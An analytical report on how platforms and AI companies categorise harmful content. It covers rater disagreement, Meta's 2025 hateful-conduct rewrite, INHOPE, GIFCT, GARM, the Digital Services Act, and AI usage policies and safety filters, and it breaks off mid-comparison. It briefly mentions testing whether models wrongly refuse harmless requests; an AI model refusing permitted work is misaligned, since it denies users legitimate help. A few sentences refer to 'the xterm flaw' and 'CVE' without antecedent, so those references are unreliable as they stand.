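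In *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, Banko, MacKeen and Ray (2020) made it a design principle not to put two behaviours in one category if they lead to different actions. In most countries, for example, a platform must report sexual images of children to the police, but an insult that uses sexual words rarely has legal consequences. Categories drawn this way are easier to enforce, but platforms with different rules will need different categories, which is one reason these schemes multiply.

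In practice, platforms often leave up content that falls into a category they prohibit. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had people use Twitter's own policy to label tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, about 80 per cent of the tweets labelled hateful were still online.

### Three attempts at a common scheme

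Banko and colleagues worked for Sentropy, a company that made moderation software. They compared the policies of six platforms with a human rights treaty and advice from campaigners and health experts. From this they arrived at 13 types of harm in four groups: hate and harassment, self-inflicted harm, ideological harm, and exploitation. They avoided defining types with words like "toxic", which people interpret differently, and listed what each type includes and excludes. For example, an attack on Muslims is an "identity attack", but a statement that a religion should cease to exist is not. One post can belong to several types.

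They planned to report later on how well the definitions worked, but the paper includes no test with raters. Eight months after the paper appeared, Discord, a chat platform, bought Sentropy. TechSpot (2021) reported that Sentropy was winding down its products to work on Discord's moderation. The typology was public, but Sentropy, which had the best reason to maintain it for everyone, now served only one platform.

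In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied the severity of harmful content rather than its type. They interviewed 40 experts, most of them in content policy and moderation, and 12 ordinary users, and had each person rank 20 kinds of content by severity. From the interviews they derived four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that make a harm more or less severe, such as its scale and the vulnerability of the target.

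Almost all participants considered direct harm to children the most severe, but they disagreed about a parent who posts a picture of a child in the bath. One gave weight to the parent's innocent intent, and another to what a stranger might do with the picture. They also disagreed about whether abuse is worse in public or in private. The researchers chose not to produce a ranking, so a platform can use their framework to organise a discussion of severity but still has to decide for itself which harms are worse.

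The World Economic Forum published its typology in 2023, with input from regulators, technology companies, universities and campaign groups. Its three headings are content (harmful material), contact (harm through interactions with other people) and conduct (harmful behaviour that technology makes possible). Inman Grant, Hildreth and Bantourakis explain in *Creating a common language to address online harm* that the typology is not prescriptive or exhaustive, gives no severity ratings and is not a strict guide to complying with the law. That probably made it easier for organisations with conflicting rules to endorse. It also means two platforms can both adopt the typology and treat the same post in opposite ways.

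Leaving out points of disagreement also helped CVE, but its numbers alone were still enough to link databases. A heading as broad as "content" can't link databases, and it is too vague to guide a moderator's decisions.

### How much raters disagree

Researchers who build datasets of abusive posts have the same problem. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared the categories in six public datasets. They concluded that researchers were using many different definitions for equivalent concepts, which made most of the datasets incompatible. A program trained on one dataset to find "hateful" posts may therefore do badly on another simply because the two datasets define "hateful" differently.

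Even within one project, raters often disagree. Banko and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which some raters saw Twitter's definition of hate speech and others saw none. Those who saw the definition were more likely to want a tweet banned, but agreement was still poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.3 at best. They contrast this with a 2016 project that used an eleven-point definition of racist and sexist attacks and reached a kappa of 0.84. This suggests that detailed criteria help, but the projects also differed in their raters and tweets, and a few people with similar views can agree closely under almost any definition.

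Raters' judgments of toxicity vary with their own beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked people about their beliefs and had them rate posts for toxicity. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The average of such ratings therefore depends on who is in the sample.

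In a much larger exercise, Tonneau and colleagues recruited 36 raters and had three native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Insults that did not target a protected group counted as "offensive", and Twitter allowed them. The raters had a codebook based on Twitter's policy and had to redo a batch if they missed any of the known examples hidden in it. Agreement was still only moderate, with a kappa of 0.50 (in a version for more than two raters).

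That figure needs careful interpretation because it covers disagreement across all three labels. It includes disputes over whether a tweet was offensive or neutral, which did not affect whether Twitter's policy banned it. Hateful tweets were also rare, at about 0.3 per cent.

Agreement among raters on English tweets from around the world was 0.42, but on tweets from a single English-speaking country it ranged from 0.51 for Kenya to 0.64 for the United States. Perhaps raters found it easier to judge posts from one place, whose slang and politics they knew. But when raters separated violent hate from other hate, agreement was higher for worldwide English tweets than for tweets from any of the four countries. That comparison used only 100 to 300 tweets per sample.

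Disagreement doesn't fully explain why so much hate stayed online. Raters agreed even less about scams (average kappa 0.25 across languages), yet scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, compared with at most 3 points for hateful tweets. Twitter may have caught scammers by how their accounts behaved, without having to judge the text, but Tonneau and colleagues mainly blame how the company allocated its resources.

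### Language models as moderators

A platform could try to avoid disagreement by having one AI model apply the policy to every post. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on the tweets in their dataset. The model found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many that were not hateful.

Models also apply the same policy differently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave several models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and asked them to cite the rules behind their decisions. The models usually chose the same label. The correlation between the rules cited by gemma4 and gemini3.5 was 0.87 when the two agreed on a label and 0.48 when they disagreed. Like the xterm flaw, one post fitted more than one category, and gemma4 labelled it "intolerance" because it targeted Christian sentiments, while qwen3.5 labelled it "rude"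 because of its crude language. Of two people who reviewed the answers, one accepted both and the other preferred gemma4's.

More detailed instructions changed only 4 to 5 per cent of each model's decisions. That is good for consistency, but it suggests that a platform can't count on a longer policy to change a model's borderline decisions.

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) had each model judge the same posts while playing people with different political outlooks, so only the point of view varied. On 688 posts from a dataset called CAD, Llama-3.1-70B's average agreement (kappa) was 0.56 between characters with the same ideology and 0.39 between characters with different ones. On another dataset the figures were closer, at 0.77 and 0.70. Characters agreed less when their ideologies differed, but on CAD they often disagreed even when they supposedly shared one. Models may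 play political types as caricatures, so these figures are only weak evidence about real moderators.

### Wording, context and values

Raters disagree for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Sometimes the wording is vague. In the introduction to its policy, Meta promises to remove "expressions of contempt or disgust", but the only such expressions in its list of banned content are those suggesting that a group makes people sick. An older version of the policy banned "I can't stand" followed by the name of a religious group. The current public text doesn't make clear whether that phrase still breaks the rule, and Meta could clarify this by adding one sentence.

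Sometimes raters lack context. A slur may be an attack, a quotation or a joke among members of the group it refers to, and raters often can't tell which from the text alone. Tonneau's raters saw only the text. A company can improve its guidelines by instructing moderators to check the conversation and the author's profile, but this works only if it also shows them that information and gives them time to read it.

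The remaining disagreements are about values. For example, Banko and colleagues would class the claim that gay people are mentally ill as a severe identity attack, because they count generalisations about a group's mental instability as dehumanising. Meta used to ban the claim as an insult, but has allowed it since January 2025. Each of these rules is clearly worded, and a moderator needs no further context to apply it. Some people think removing the claim suppresses religious or political opinion, while others think leaving it up degrades gay people and drives them off the platform.

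A clear guideline can still make moderators agree about this post by adopting one side's answer. If Meta trains them all to apply its current rule, their kappa may approach 1, but the public will remain as divided as before. High agreement therefore shows that moderators have understood the rule, not that users accept it.

Researchers could separate these causes by asking raters whether the post breaks the rule and, separately, whether the platform should remove it. If raters disagree about whether the post breaks the rule, the researchers can clarify the rule or supply more context and ask again. If raters agree that it breaks the rule but disagree about removing it, the dispute is probably about values.

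### One label or several

Most datasets record a single label for each post, usually the majority's choice, which can hide a lot of dissent. Banko and colleagues mention a 2017 dataset in which 5 per cent of the tweets were called hate speech by most of their raters, but only 1.3 per cent by all of them. About three-quarters of the "hateful" tweets had at least one dissenter. A program trained on the majority labels would learn to treat all the "hateful" tweets as equally clear cases.

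Keeping every rater's label preserves this information. If the raters who disagree with the majority about a certain kind of post mostly belong to the group it mentions, a platform would probably want to know that before adopting the majority's label. Gordon, Lam and colleagues went further in *Jury Learning* (2022), building a system in which a developer chooses the make-up of a "jury" and a model predicts how its members would vote.

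Moderators still have to make a yes-or-no decision about removing a post, even when raters disagree. Someone also has to choose the jury, which is itself a value judgement. Tonneau and colleagues collected three labels per tweet, but their lead author reviewed every tweet that any rater had called hateful, so the final labels depended heavily on one person's reading.

But several labels can lead to a better decision rule. A platform could remove posts that all its reviewers consider hateful. When reviewers disagree, it could add a warning to the post or send it to a more senior reviewer. The main cost is labour. Tonneau and colleagues assumed in their simulation that a moderator earns $20 an hour and reviews 100 tweets in that time. At that rate, three opinions on a tweet cost 60 cents, compared with 20 cents for one. Platforms could limit the expense by having software pick out the posts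 most likely to be hateful, which existing programs do fairly well.

### Meta redraws a category

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its "hate speech" policy "hateful conduct" and rewrote much of it. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, documented the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Comparing the old and new texts shows how far the boundary moved:

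| Content | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Calling people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation | Banned | Explicitly allowed |
| Arguing that women should not hold military, police or teaching jobs | Covered by the ban on economic exclusion | Explicitly allowed |
| Calling transgender people "it" | Listed as banned | No longer listed |
| Saying "I hate" a protected group | Listed as banned | No longer listed |

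Some edits clarified or shortened the text, but the new permissions reflect a different judgement about which opinions people should be free to express. Meta justified the permission on mental illness by citing "political and religious discourse". It also deleted a sentence that had linked hate speech to intimidation and offline violence (Fortune, 2025). The company itself was divided, and employees told 404 Media that colleagues were furious.

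At the same time, according to ASIS International (2026), Meta scaled back the automated systems that looked for hateful conduct, bullying and incitement to violence. This makes the effect of the new definition hard to isolate.

Facebook removed 3.4 million posts for hateful content in early 2025, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The drop could reflect the narrower definition, less searching for such posts, or both.

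Meta presents the change as a reduction in mistakes, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall in US enforcement mistakes at more than 75 per cent. But a company that removes fewer posts will also remove fewer by mistake, even if its judgement hasn't improved. The share of removals that are correct is more informative. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put this at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram in mid-2026, across all its policies. Meta only began publishing the measure in 2025, so there is no published figure from before the change for comparison.

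The dispute over whether users now see more hate depends on how hate is defined. A Meta spokesman told the news agency AFP that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Prevalence is Meta's estimate of how often content that breaks its rules appears. The estimate no longer includes posts that Meta now allows, so it could stay flat while users saw more of what the old policy banned.

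Prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said that nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent, and attributed this to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made its own count from nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that hateful comments rose from 6,900 before the change to more than 30,000 after it, and threats of violence from 1,800 to 7,600. These are raw counts, so any increase in total comments would account for part of the rise, and politicians attract unusual amounts of abuse. The rewritten hateful-conduct policy did not permit threats, however, so weaker enforcement or angrier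 politics is a more likely explanation for their increase than the new definition.

In early 2026, another campaign group, the Anti-Defamation League, reported to Instagram 253 accounts and posts that it considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 7 per cent of them, according to Israel National News (2026). This is evidence that the group's judgement and Meta's differ widely, but a single test can't show whether Instagram would have removed more before 2025.

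Measuring the effect of the new definition would require labeling random samples of posts from before and after January 2025 under both versions of the policy. Comparing the two sets of labels would show how much content the new version allows that the old one prohibited. Comparing the earlier and later posts under either version would show whether users had started posting more of it.

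## Sharing content categories across platforms: law, advertisers and politics

Meta could rewrite its definition of hateful conduct on its own because no other company had to use it. When many companies share a set of categories, somebody has to choose the wording for all of them, and each company needs a reason to go along with it. Four shared schemes have had very different fates:

| Scheme | Who set the categories | Cost of taking part | Pressure to comply | Outcome |
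|---|---|---|---|---|
| INHOPE's schema for child abuse images | Hotlines, police and other experts, working from national laws | Training analysts and matching labels to each country's law | Criminal law against the images themselves | Now in its third version |
| GIFCT's database of terrorist content | Technology companies | Membership conditions and, since 2025, compulsory dues | Membership rules | Grew to 39 members but lost X |
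| GARM's advertising standards | An advertisers' trade body | Exposure to antitrust claims | Advertisers' spending | Closed in August 2024 |
| Digital Services Act categories | European Commission | Staff and software to report each decision | Law, backed by fines | In force, but platforms use them unevenly |

### Child abuse images: one description for many laws

People who come across sexual images of children online can report them to a hotline, whose analysts assess the material and try to get illegal images removed. INHOPE is an association of such hotlines in about 50 jurisdictions. The hotlines need one another because the material crosses borders. Servers in 86 countries hosted it in 2024, according to *A record number of two and a half million URLs*, a summary by Hungary's media regulator, NMHH.

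Hotlines, police and companies exchange hashes, which are digital fingerprints calculated from files. Anyone who has an image's hash can recognise another copy of the image but can't recreate it. Like a CVE number, a hash identifies an item but doesn't show what is wrong with it. Companies have some freedom over whether to use hashes. US law, for example, has long required companies to report the abuse images they find, but not to search for such images.

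The labels attached to the hashes cause the difficulty. INHOPE's *What is the Universal Classification Schema?* explains that organisations categorise and hash images according to their own countries' laws, which define illegal material very differently. For instance, British law bans possession of some sexual drawings of children, while Japan excluded manga and anime from its 2014 ban on possession. A British hotline's "illegal" label on such a drawing would not help a Japanese hotline.

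In 2022 INHOPE asked a group of experts to search the world's laws for the core features of illegal material. They turned these features into labels with definitions, and INHOPE launched the result in March 2023, according to Safe Online's *A universal language for CSAM classification*, published by the organisation that funded the work. INHOPE designed the schema to work in three steps:

1. An analyst labels what the image shows.
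2. A mapping links each combination of labels to the law of each country.
3. Software uses the mapping to work out where the image is illegal.

INHOPE's *The future of the Universal Classification Schema* proposed building the mapping from a set of annotated images covering every possible combination of labels. Hotlines would then classify these images under their own countries' laws.

This design separates the category from the decision rule, whereas Meta's policy combines them. British and Japanese analysts could both label a picture as a drawing and then apply different laws to it. They may still disagree about what a picture shows, such as a child's age, but age is probably clear in most cases. In the INHOPE figures that NMHH quotes, 93 per cent of victims were aged 3 to 13 and fewer than 7 per cent were 14 to 17.

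According to INHOPE's *Launching Version 3 of the Universal Classification Schema*, police, technology companies and policymakers helped the hotlines develop the latest version. But Safe Online (2024) found that governments had not consistently adopted agreed terms in their laws and policies. INHOPE's *Global CSAM Legislative Overview 2024*, which covers 61 countries, also describes inconsistencies between national laws.

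### Terrorist content: beyond the United Nations list

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members also share hashes. If YouTube finds an execution video that fits GIFCT's categories, it can add the video's hash to a shared database. When someone uploads the same video to another member's service, that company gets a match and decides what to do under its own rules.

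Countries have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, so GIFCT relied on a list that governments had already drawn up. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database at first took only images and videos from groups under UN Security Council sanctions aimed at al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

In March 2019 a white supremacist with no connection to any group on the list attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live. The list did not cover his footage, so GIFCT created a separate label for it. Later that year it began accepting material from other attackers who filmed their violence, and after a review in 2021 it added manifestos and branded propaganda. Members can now label content by behaviour, such as recruitment, as well as by listed group or by attack.

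Chris Meserole, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Vice after the Christchurch attack that companies face political consequences for blocking white nationalists that they don't face for blocking jihadists. GIFCT tried to limit disagreement by focusing on severe content and setting thresholds that most members could accept.

Its largest category still requires a lot of judgement. By the end of 2025 about 92 per cent of the hashes had a behavioural label, and for three-quarters of these the label was glorification of terrorist acts. Whether a clip glorifies an attack or documents it can depend on the post it appears in. Imminent, credible threats, which should be easier to agree on, made up only 2 per cent.

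Critics also object to the database's coverage and secrecy. It holds about 2.4 million hashes representing 408,000 distinct items, of which only about 200 are texts. The killing of one man in Udaipur, India, accounts for 119,764 hashes, the Christchurch attack for 90,772, and a shooting at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, for three. These numbers probably reflect how many altered copies circulated and which companies hashed them, so they are a poor guide to an attack's gravity.

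Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database, so outside researchers can't test the labels. Members had commented on about 2 per cent of the hashes by the end of 2025. Nearly all these comments agreed with the label, but members chose what to comment on, so this isn't a fair measure of how often members agree on labels. Some mistakes may also become impossible to find, because nobody can recreate a video from its hash and companies delete the originals when their retention periods end. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes a working group's proposals to improve transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT promised to put into practice during 2025.

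GIFCT members must publicly ban terrorist activity, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. Since 2025 they have also had to pay dues. Seven companies joined that year, a record, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic. X, formerly Twitter, left to concentrate on its internal safety work. Fewer companies use the categories than belong to GIFCT, however, since it names only 23 services and companies that have connected to the database or are connecting to it.

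### Advertising: a common floor and the antitrust cases

Companies usually don't want their online ads to appear beside a beheading video. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to set common standards for avoiding this. The standards included a "Brand Safety Floor", a list of content categories that should carry no advertising.

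The floor combined a category with a decision rule that could cost websites and platforms a lot of money. X sued GARM, the WFA and several advertisers in August 2024, alleging that they had together withheld billions of dollars because they disagreed with its moderation policies. Two days later GARM announced that it would halt its activities. Webster (2024) reported in *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* that GARM couldn't afford to fight the case.

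Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's suit on 26 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). Boyle held that X had failed to show harm from an antitrust violation, even if it had lost revenue or cut its prices. A federal court also dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble but left Rumble free to file again, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

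GARM stayed closed after the court victory. On 29 July 2026 X and the WFA announced a settlement (Sriram, 2026, *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*). In their joint statement, the WFA said it would neither revive GARM nor create a similar programme.

In April 2026, the US competition regulator, the FTC, and eight states accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding through GARM and another trade group. All three agreed to settle. Omnicom and IPG had accepted a similar order in September 2025 as a condition of their merger, so when Havas also agreed to settle in June 2026, the FTC had orders covering all of the "Big Six" agencies.

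The FTC argues that agencies should compete to protect their clients' reputations, and that a common floor removed a reason to do so. It objected most to the category of "misinformation", which it said had served to cut off revenue from disfavoured political views. According to PPC Land, the complaint also quotes a message in which GARM's leader used a line from the film *Fight Club* to tell participants not to talk about their work. The message suggests secrecy but doesn't prove that the categories were politically biased or that advertisers would have spent more without them.

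Because the agencies settled, no court has decided whether their use of common categories broke the law. The orders still forbid the largest US agencies from agreeing to set common brand-safety standards, though each advertiser can decide for itself what to avoid. MediaPost reported that an agency may use a list of approved or excluded publishers only if a particular client has expressly directed it to develop one.

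### European law: one form, many ways to fill it in

Large platforms can't leave the Digital Services Act's scheme, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act. They have to file statements of reasons in the public database, and since July 2025 they have also had to use a common template to compile totals for their periodic reports.

Trujillo and colleagues compared the first of these reports, covering the second half of 2025, with 630 million statements in the database from the same eight platforms. The two sources should broadly match because they describe the same decisions. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative over breaches of their own terms, these were the totals:

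| Platform | Database (millions) | Platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

YouTube's report lists more than 170 times as many actions on user content as the database does. Snapchat's report, by contrast, lists only 2,961 actions taken after users flagged illegal content, while the database lists 1.76 million. The comparison doesn't show which source is right, and companies may count actions differently in each. But a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about how Snapchat moderates content depending on which source they used.

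Platforms also fill in the same fields differently. When a post breaks both the law and the platform's rules, LinkedIn and Pinterest record it as a breach of their rules. Snapchat does too, but it was the only platform that regularly ticked a further box to mark the content as also illegal, doing so in 28.9 per cent of cases. Using the database to compare the amount of illegal content on these platforms would therefore mostly show differences in how they report it.

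Pinterest put all its items under the content type "other". X reported making nearly all its decisions without automation and on the day the post appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Platforms have also long left optional fields blank. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, found that only 3 of 16 platforms stated the language of the content.

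Some of the inconsistency may come from the categories. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, compared them with the terms and conditions of 31 services, using a list of 17 categories instead of the 16 in the Commission's manual. The catch-all "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" has subcategories for age restrictions and banned goods, although other categories already cover protection of minors and prohibited products. Any breach of a platform's terms fits the catch-all. As with the xterm flaw, the scheme has no rule for choosing between it and a more specific category.

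Ranucci and colleagues then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to sort passages from 447 policy documents into the categories. The catch-all made up 21.4 per cent of the model's assignments, often alongside a more specific category. This is weak evidence, because only about 30 per cent of the model's assignments matched those of a researcher who labelled 75 passages by hand. The overlap in the published subcategories is more convincing, since anyone can check it.

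The list also suits some services better than others. Prohibited or unsafe products made up roughly a fifth of the model's specific labels for online shops, but less than half a per cent for adult sites. Wikipedia's rules matched only two of the 14 specific categories.

Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that over 99.8 per cent of statements rely on a platform's own terms instead of a law. They sometimes treat this as the share filed under the catch-all category, but the figure comes from a separate field that records the legal or contractual ground. A platform can cite its own terms and still choose "scams" or "violence" as the category.

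So far, the legal mandate has standardised the forms much more reliably than how platforms use them. The forms are still useful because their common format let Trujillo and colleagues check the reports systematically with software for the first time. The two sources' totals for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest differ by less than 10 per cent, so large platforms can evidently keep them fairly close.

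Even if two platforms report matching totals, they might put the same post in different categories. Outsiders can't check this with the database because it leaves out the posts to protect privacy. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to run automatic checks before reports are published and to define terms more precisely. Automatic checks would catch a wrong language code, but deciding which decisions count as "automated" requires a better definition.

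### Law, money and politics

A simple explanation is that categories converge where countries' laws already agree and split where they redistribute money or political advantage. INHOPE and GARM seem to fit this explanation. Most countries ban the core material that INHOPE's hotlines handle, and no political party wants to defend it. GARM's standards affected who received advertising money, and they became part of a fight over political bias.

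GIFCT fits less well because its members moved beyond the UN list without a comparable international list of far-right terrorists, and more companies joined. Both happened even though Jonathan Russell, who chairs its advisory committee, saw less international consensus in 2025 than in earlier years on how to define the problem.

GARM is a partial counterexample. No law required advertisers to adopt common standards, yet they maintained them for five years because they had a commercial interest in them. Antitrust law then helped to break up the arrangement. Copyright also counts against the idea that money prevents agreement. Taking down a pirated film protects one party's income at another's expense, but intellectual property was the most common category after the catch-all in Ranucci's study. Treaties and national laws had settled the basic principle long before. That finding shows only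 that platforms have similar kinds of rules, not that they apply them in the same way.

The obligations a label places on its users may matter more than whether money is at stake. INHOPE's schema leaves national law to determine whether material is illegal, and GIFCT's members each decide what to do about a match. Terrorists lose from GIFCT's labels but are unlikely to sue. GARM's floor attached a financial penalty to the label, and the penalty fell on companies that could afford lawyers.

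The European scheme doesn't fit this explanation either. Platforms keep their own rules and a category carries no penalty, yet platforms still use the categories unevenly. Perhaps they don't use the labels enough in their own work. A hotline analyst who mislabels an image makes work for the next analyst, and a GIFCT member that adds a bad hash sends other members false matches. But a platform that files a scam under "other violation" has still completed the form, and its moderators can work as they did before.

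## AI usage policies and the safety tests built on them

An AI company's harm categories have more direct effects than those social networks report to the European Commission, because the company uses them to decide which requests its models should refuse, what its filters should block and what to test before release. Many of the company's categories come from its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with a model.

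### From a rule to a filter

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) gives examples of how companies apply these rules. OpenAI removed some erotic material from GPT-4's training data because it broke the usage policy, and trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. Meta's safety training for Llama 2 targeted risks that matched the policy in the model's licence. Anthropic checked whether Claude 3 wrongly refused harmless requests as policy violations.

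A rule can lose part of its meaning at each step:

| Step | What the company produces | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Examples of requests to answer or refuse | The purpose behind a request, and harms with few examples |
| Filtering | Categories, often with a score and a threshold | Exceptions for approved customers |
| Testing | Prompts grouped by category | Rules that fit no category |

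Exceptions are especially hard to carry over from a policy to a filter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid national security and police work unless OpenAI has approved it, and a filter that checks only the request can't detect that approval. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) acknowledges that a user whose request is blocked has not necessarily broken the policy.

Detail also disappears when researchers build training data. *SafeAtlas-VL*, a 2026 project on filters for images and text, combined earlier taxonomies with the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. It used 55 narrow classes to find varied images, but the published labels give only the 15 broad categories that contain them. Other categories have too few examples. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that self-harm is rare in public data, so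 its small filter had little to learn from.

Some filter makers acknowledge that their filters encode a particular organisation's rules. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes its taxonomy as one deployment policy, "not a claim about what constitutes harm in general", and calls its categories for politics and religion normative. It presents 14 categories and leaves out a fifteenth. A company that installs another organisation's filter may therefore adopt that organisation's political judgements, including some it can't inspect.

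Categories can also change while the rules stay the same. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google announced simpler language and a new grouping of prohibited behaviour, but no new rules or changes in enforcement. Anyone tracking the policy by its headings would have recorded a change that made no difference to users.

### What 30 developers prohibited

Klyman read the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Anthropic listed 69 of them, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates only six. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, and weapons in seven.

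These counts cover only what companies spell out, and a policy can forbid more than it names. All 30 policies ban illegal content, so a company that never mentions child abuse images still prohibits them. Klyman notes that more policies name misinformation than child abuse (26 against 21), and suspects that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. A simpler explanation is that companies may see less need to list what the general ban on illegal content already covers, whereas misinformation is often legal.

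Klyman compared each pair of policies by calculating the share of the 127 prohibitions on which they matched, counting a prohibition missing from both as a match. This makes short policies look alike. Two policies with ten prohibitions each and none in common would still match on 107 of the 127, or 84 per cent. It also makes long policies look more unusual than they are. A policy with seven prohibitions, all of them also in Anthropic's policy, would match Anthropic's on only 51 per cent.

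The lengths of the policies explain only some of their differences. Anthropic and Cohere matched on less than 60 per cent, so they differed on at least 51 prohibitions. They would have differed on 23 if Anthropic's list had contained all of Cohere's. Some of the remaining differences may be in wording alone, because Klyman gave two rules the same code only when their language was nearly identical.

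These differences matter to companies that distribute other companies' models. Amazon's cloud service offered models from Anthropic and Cohere, among others. It would have had to enforce each developer's rules separately or apply the strictest version of every rule to all the models. Klyman found little evidence that distributors were enforcing developers' policies.

### 314 categories of risk

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, drawing 314 categories from eight government policies and 16 company policies. The company policies came from nine companies, because some had separate rules for their online services and their downloadable models.

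The researchers read every line of each document and did not use language models, which might have invented categories. They merged rules that differed only in phrasing. For example, OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a professional, while Google's rules for its Gemma models banned the unlicensed practice of any profession, including accounting. Law, medicine and finance became shared categories, and accounting became a category that only Google had. The researchers then grouped the 314 categories into 45 broader ones, those into 16, and the 16 into four.

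The companies' policies overlapped much less in the details than in the headings. Only four of the 45 mid-level categories appeared in every company's policies: harassment, two categories about privacy, and a catch-all for other crimes. Even the harassment policies differed. No company named more than six of the 11 harassment subcategories, which included bullying, trolling and publishing someone's private details. A test of "harassment" could therefore match the wording of one company's policy and miss much of another's.

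Zeng and colleagues created 60 of their 314 categories by combining every kind of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, and 72 more by similar combinations for privacy. Together these make up 42 per cent of the total. If a safety test gave every category equal weight, privacy and discrimination would heavily influence the score because of how the researchers built the list. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) bases a safety test on the same categories.

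The sample probably also makes the industry look more uniform than it was. The researchers left out Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba because their policies were too general to add new categories. The comparison is also dated, because its American categories come from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and companies have rewritten their policies since.

### Three policies in late 2026

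OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026 and Anthropic's on 12 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. All three forbid child sexual abuse, help with terrorism, harassment and fraud, but they differ elsewhere:

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Banned | Banned if deceptive or disruptive | No general ban; some misleading claims banned |
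| Sexually explicit content about adults | No general ban | Banned | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| Weapons development | Banned | Banned | No separate rule |
| Gambling for real money | Banned | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Sustained, needless cruelty to AI models | No separate rule | Banned | No separate rule |

The row on campaigning shows how quickly positions can change. In Klyman's study, OpenAI and Anthropic were among nine start-ups that explicitly prohibited political content, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Two years later, OpenAI still has a ban, but Anthropic has dropped most of its own.

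### One campaign message, several verdicts

Suppose a campaign asks an AI model to write 500 text messages urging women over 65 to support a ballot measure. The messages are truthful and labeled as AI-written.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid campaigning, which they define as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Messages written for one segment of voters break the rule even if a person reviews each one before sending it. But a campaign may use OpenAI's models to help draft a speech that a person will deliver, so a sentence allowed in a speech could be forbidden in a text message.

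Anthropic's early policies banned all campaign content, but users complained that this got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to deception, disruption of democratic processes, and "voter and campaign targeting". Our request would still have been banned as targeting.

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy ended the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. The policy still prohibits false election information, fake supporters and mass messages that hide their artificial origin, but none of these rules forbids targeting itself. The change took effect nine days after the US midterm elections, so the old rule applied to campaigns until the vote was over.

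Filters and tests give a third set of answers. AILuminate is a safety test from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and its first full version has 12 categories of hazard. Llama Guard is a free filter from Meta. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports that one version, Llama Guard 3 Vision, has 13 categories based on the MLCommons list. OpenAI's moderation tool, in the version released in 2024, also has 13, but they divide the field differently:

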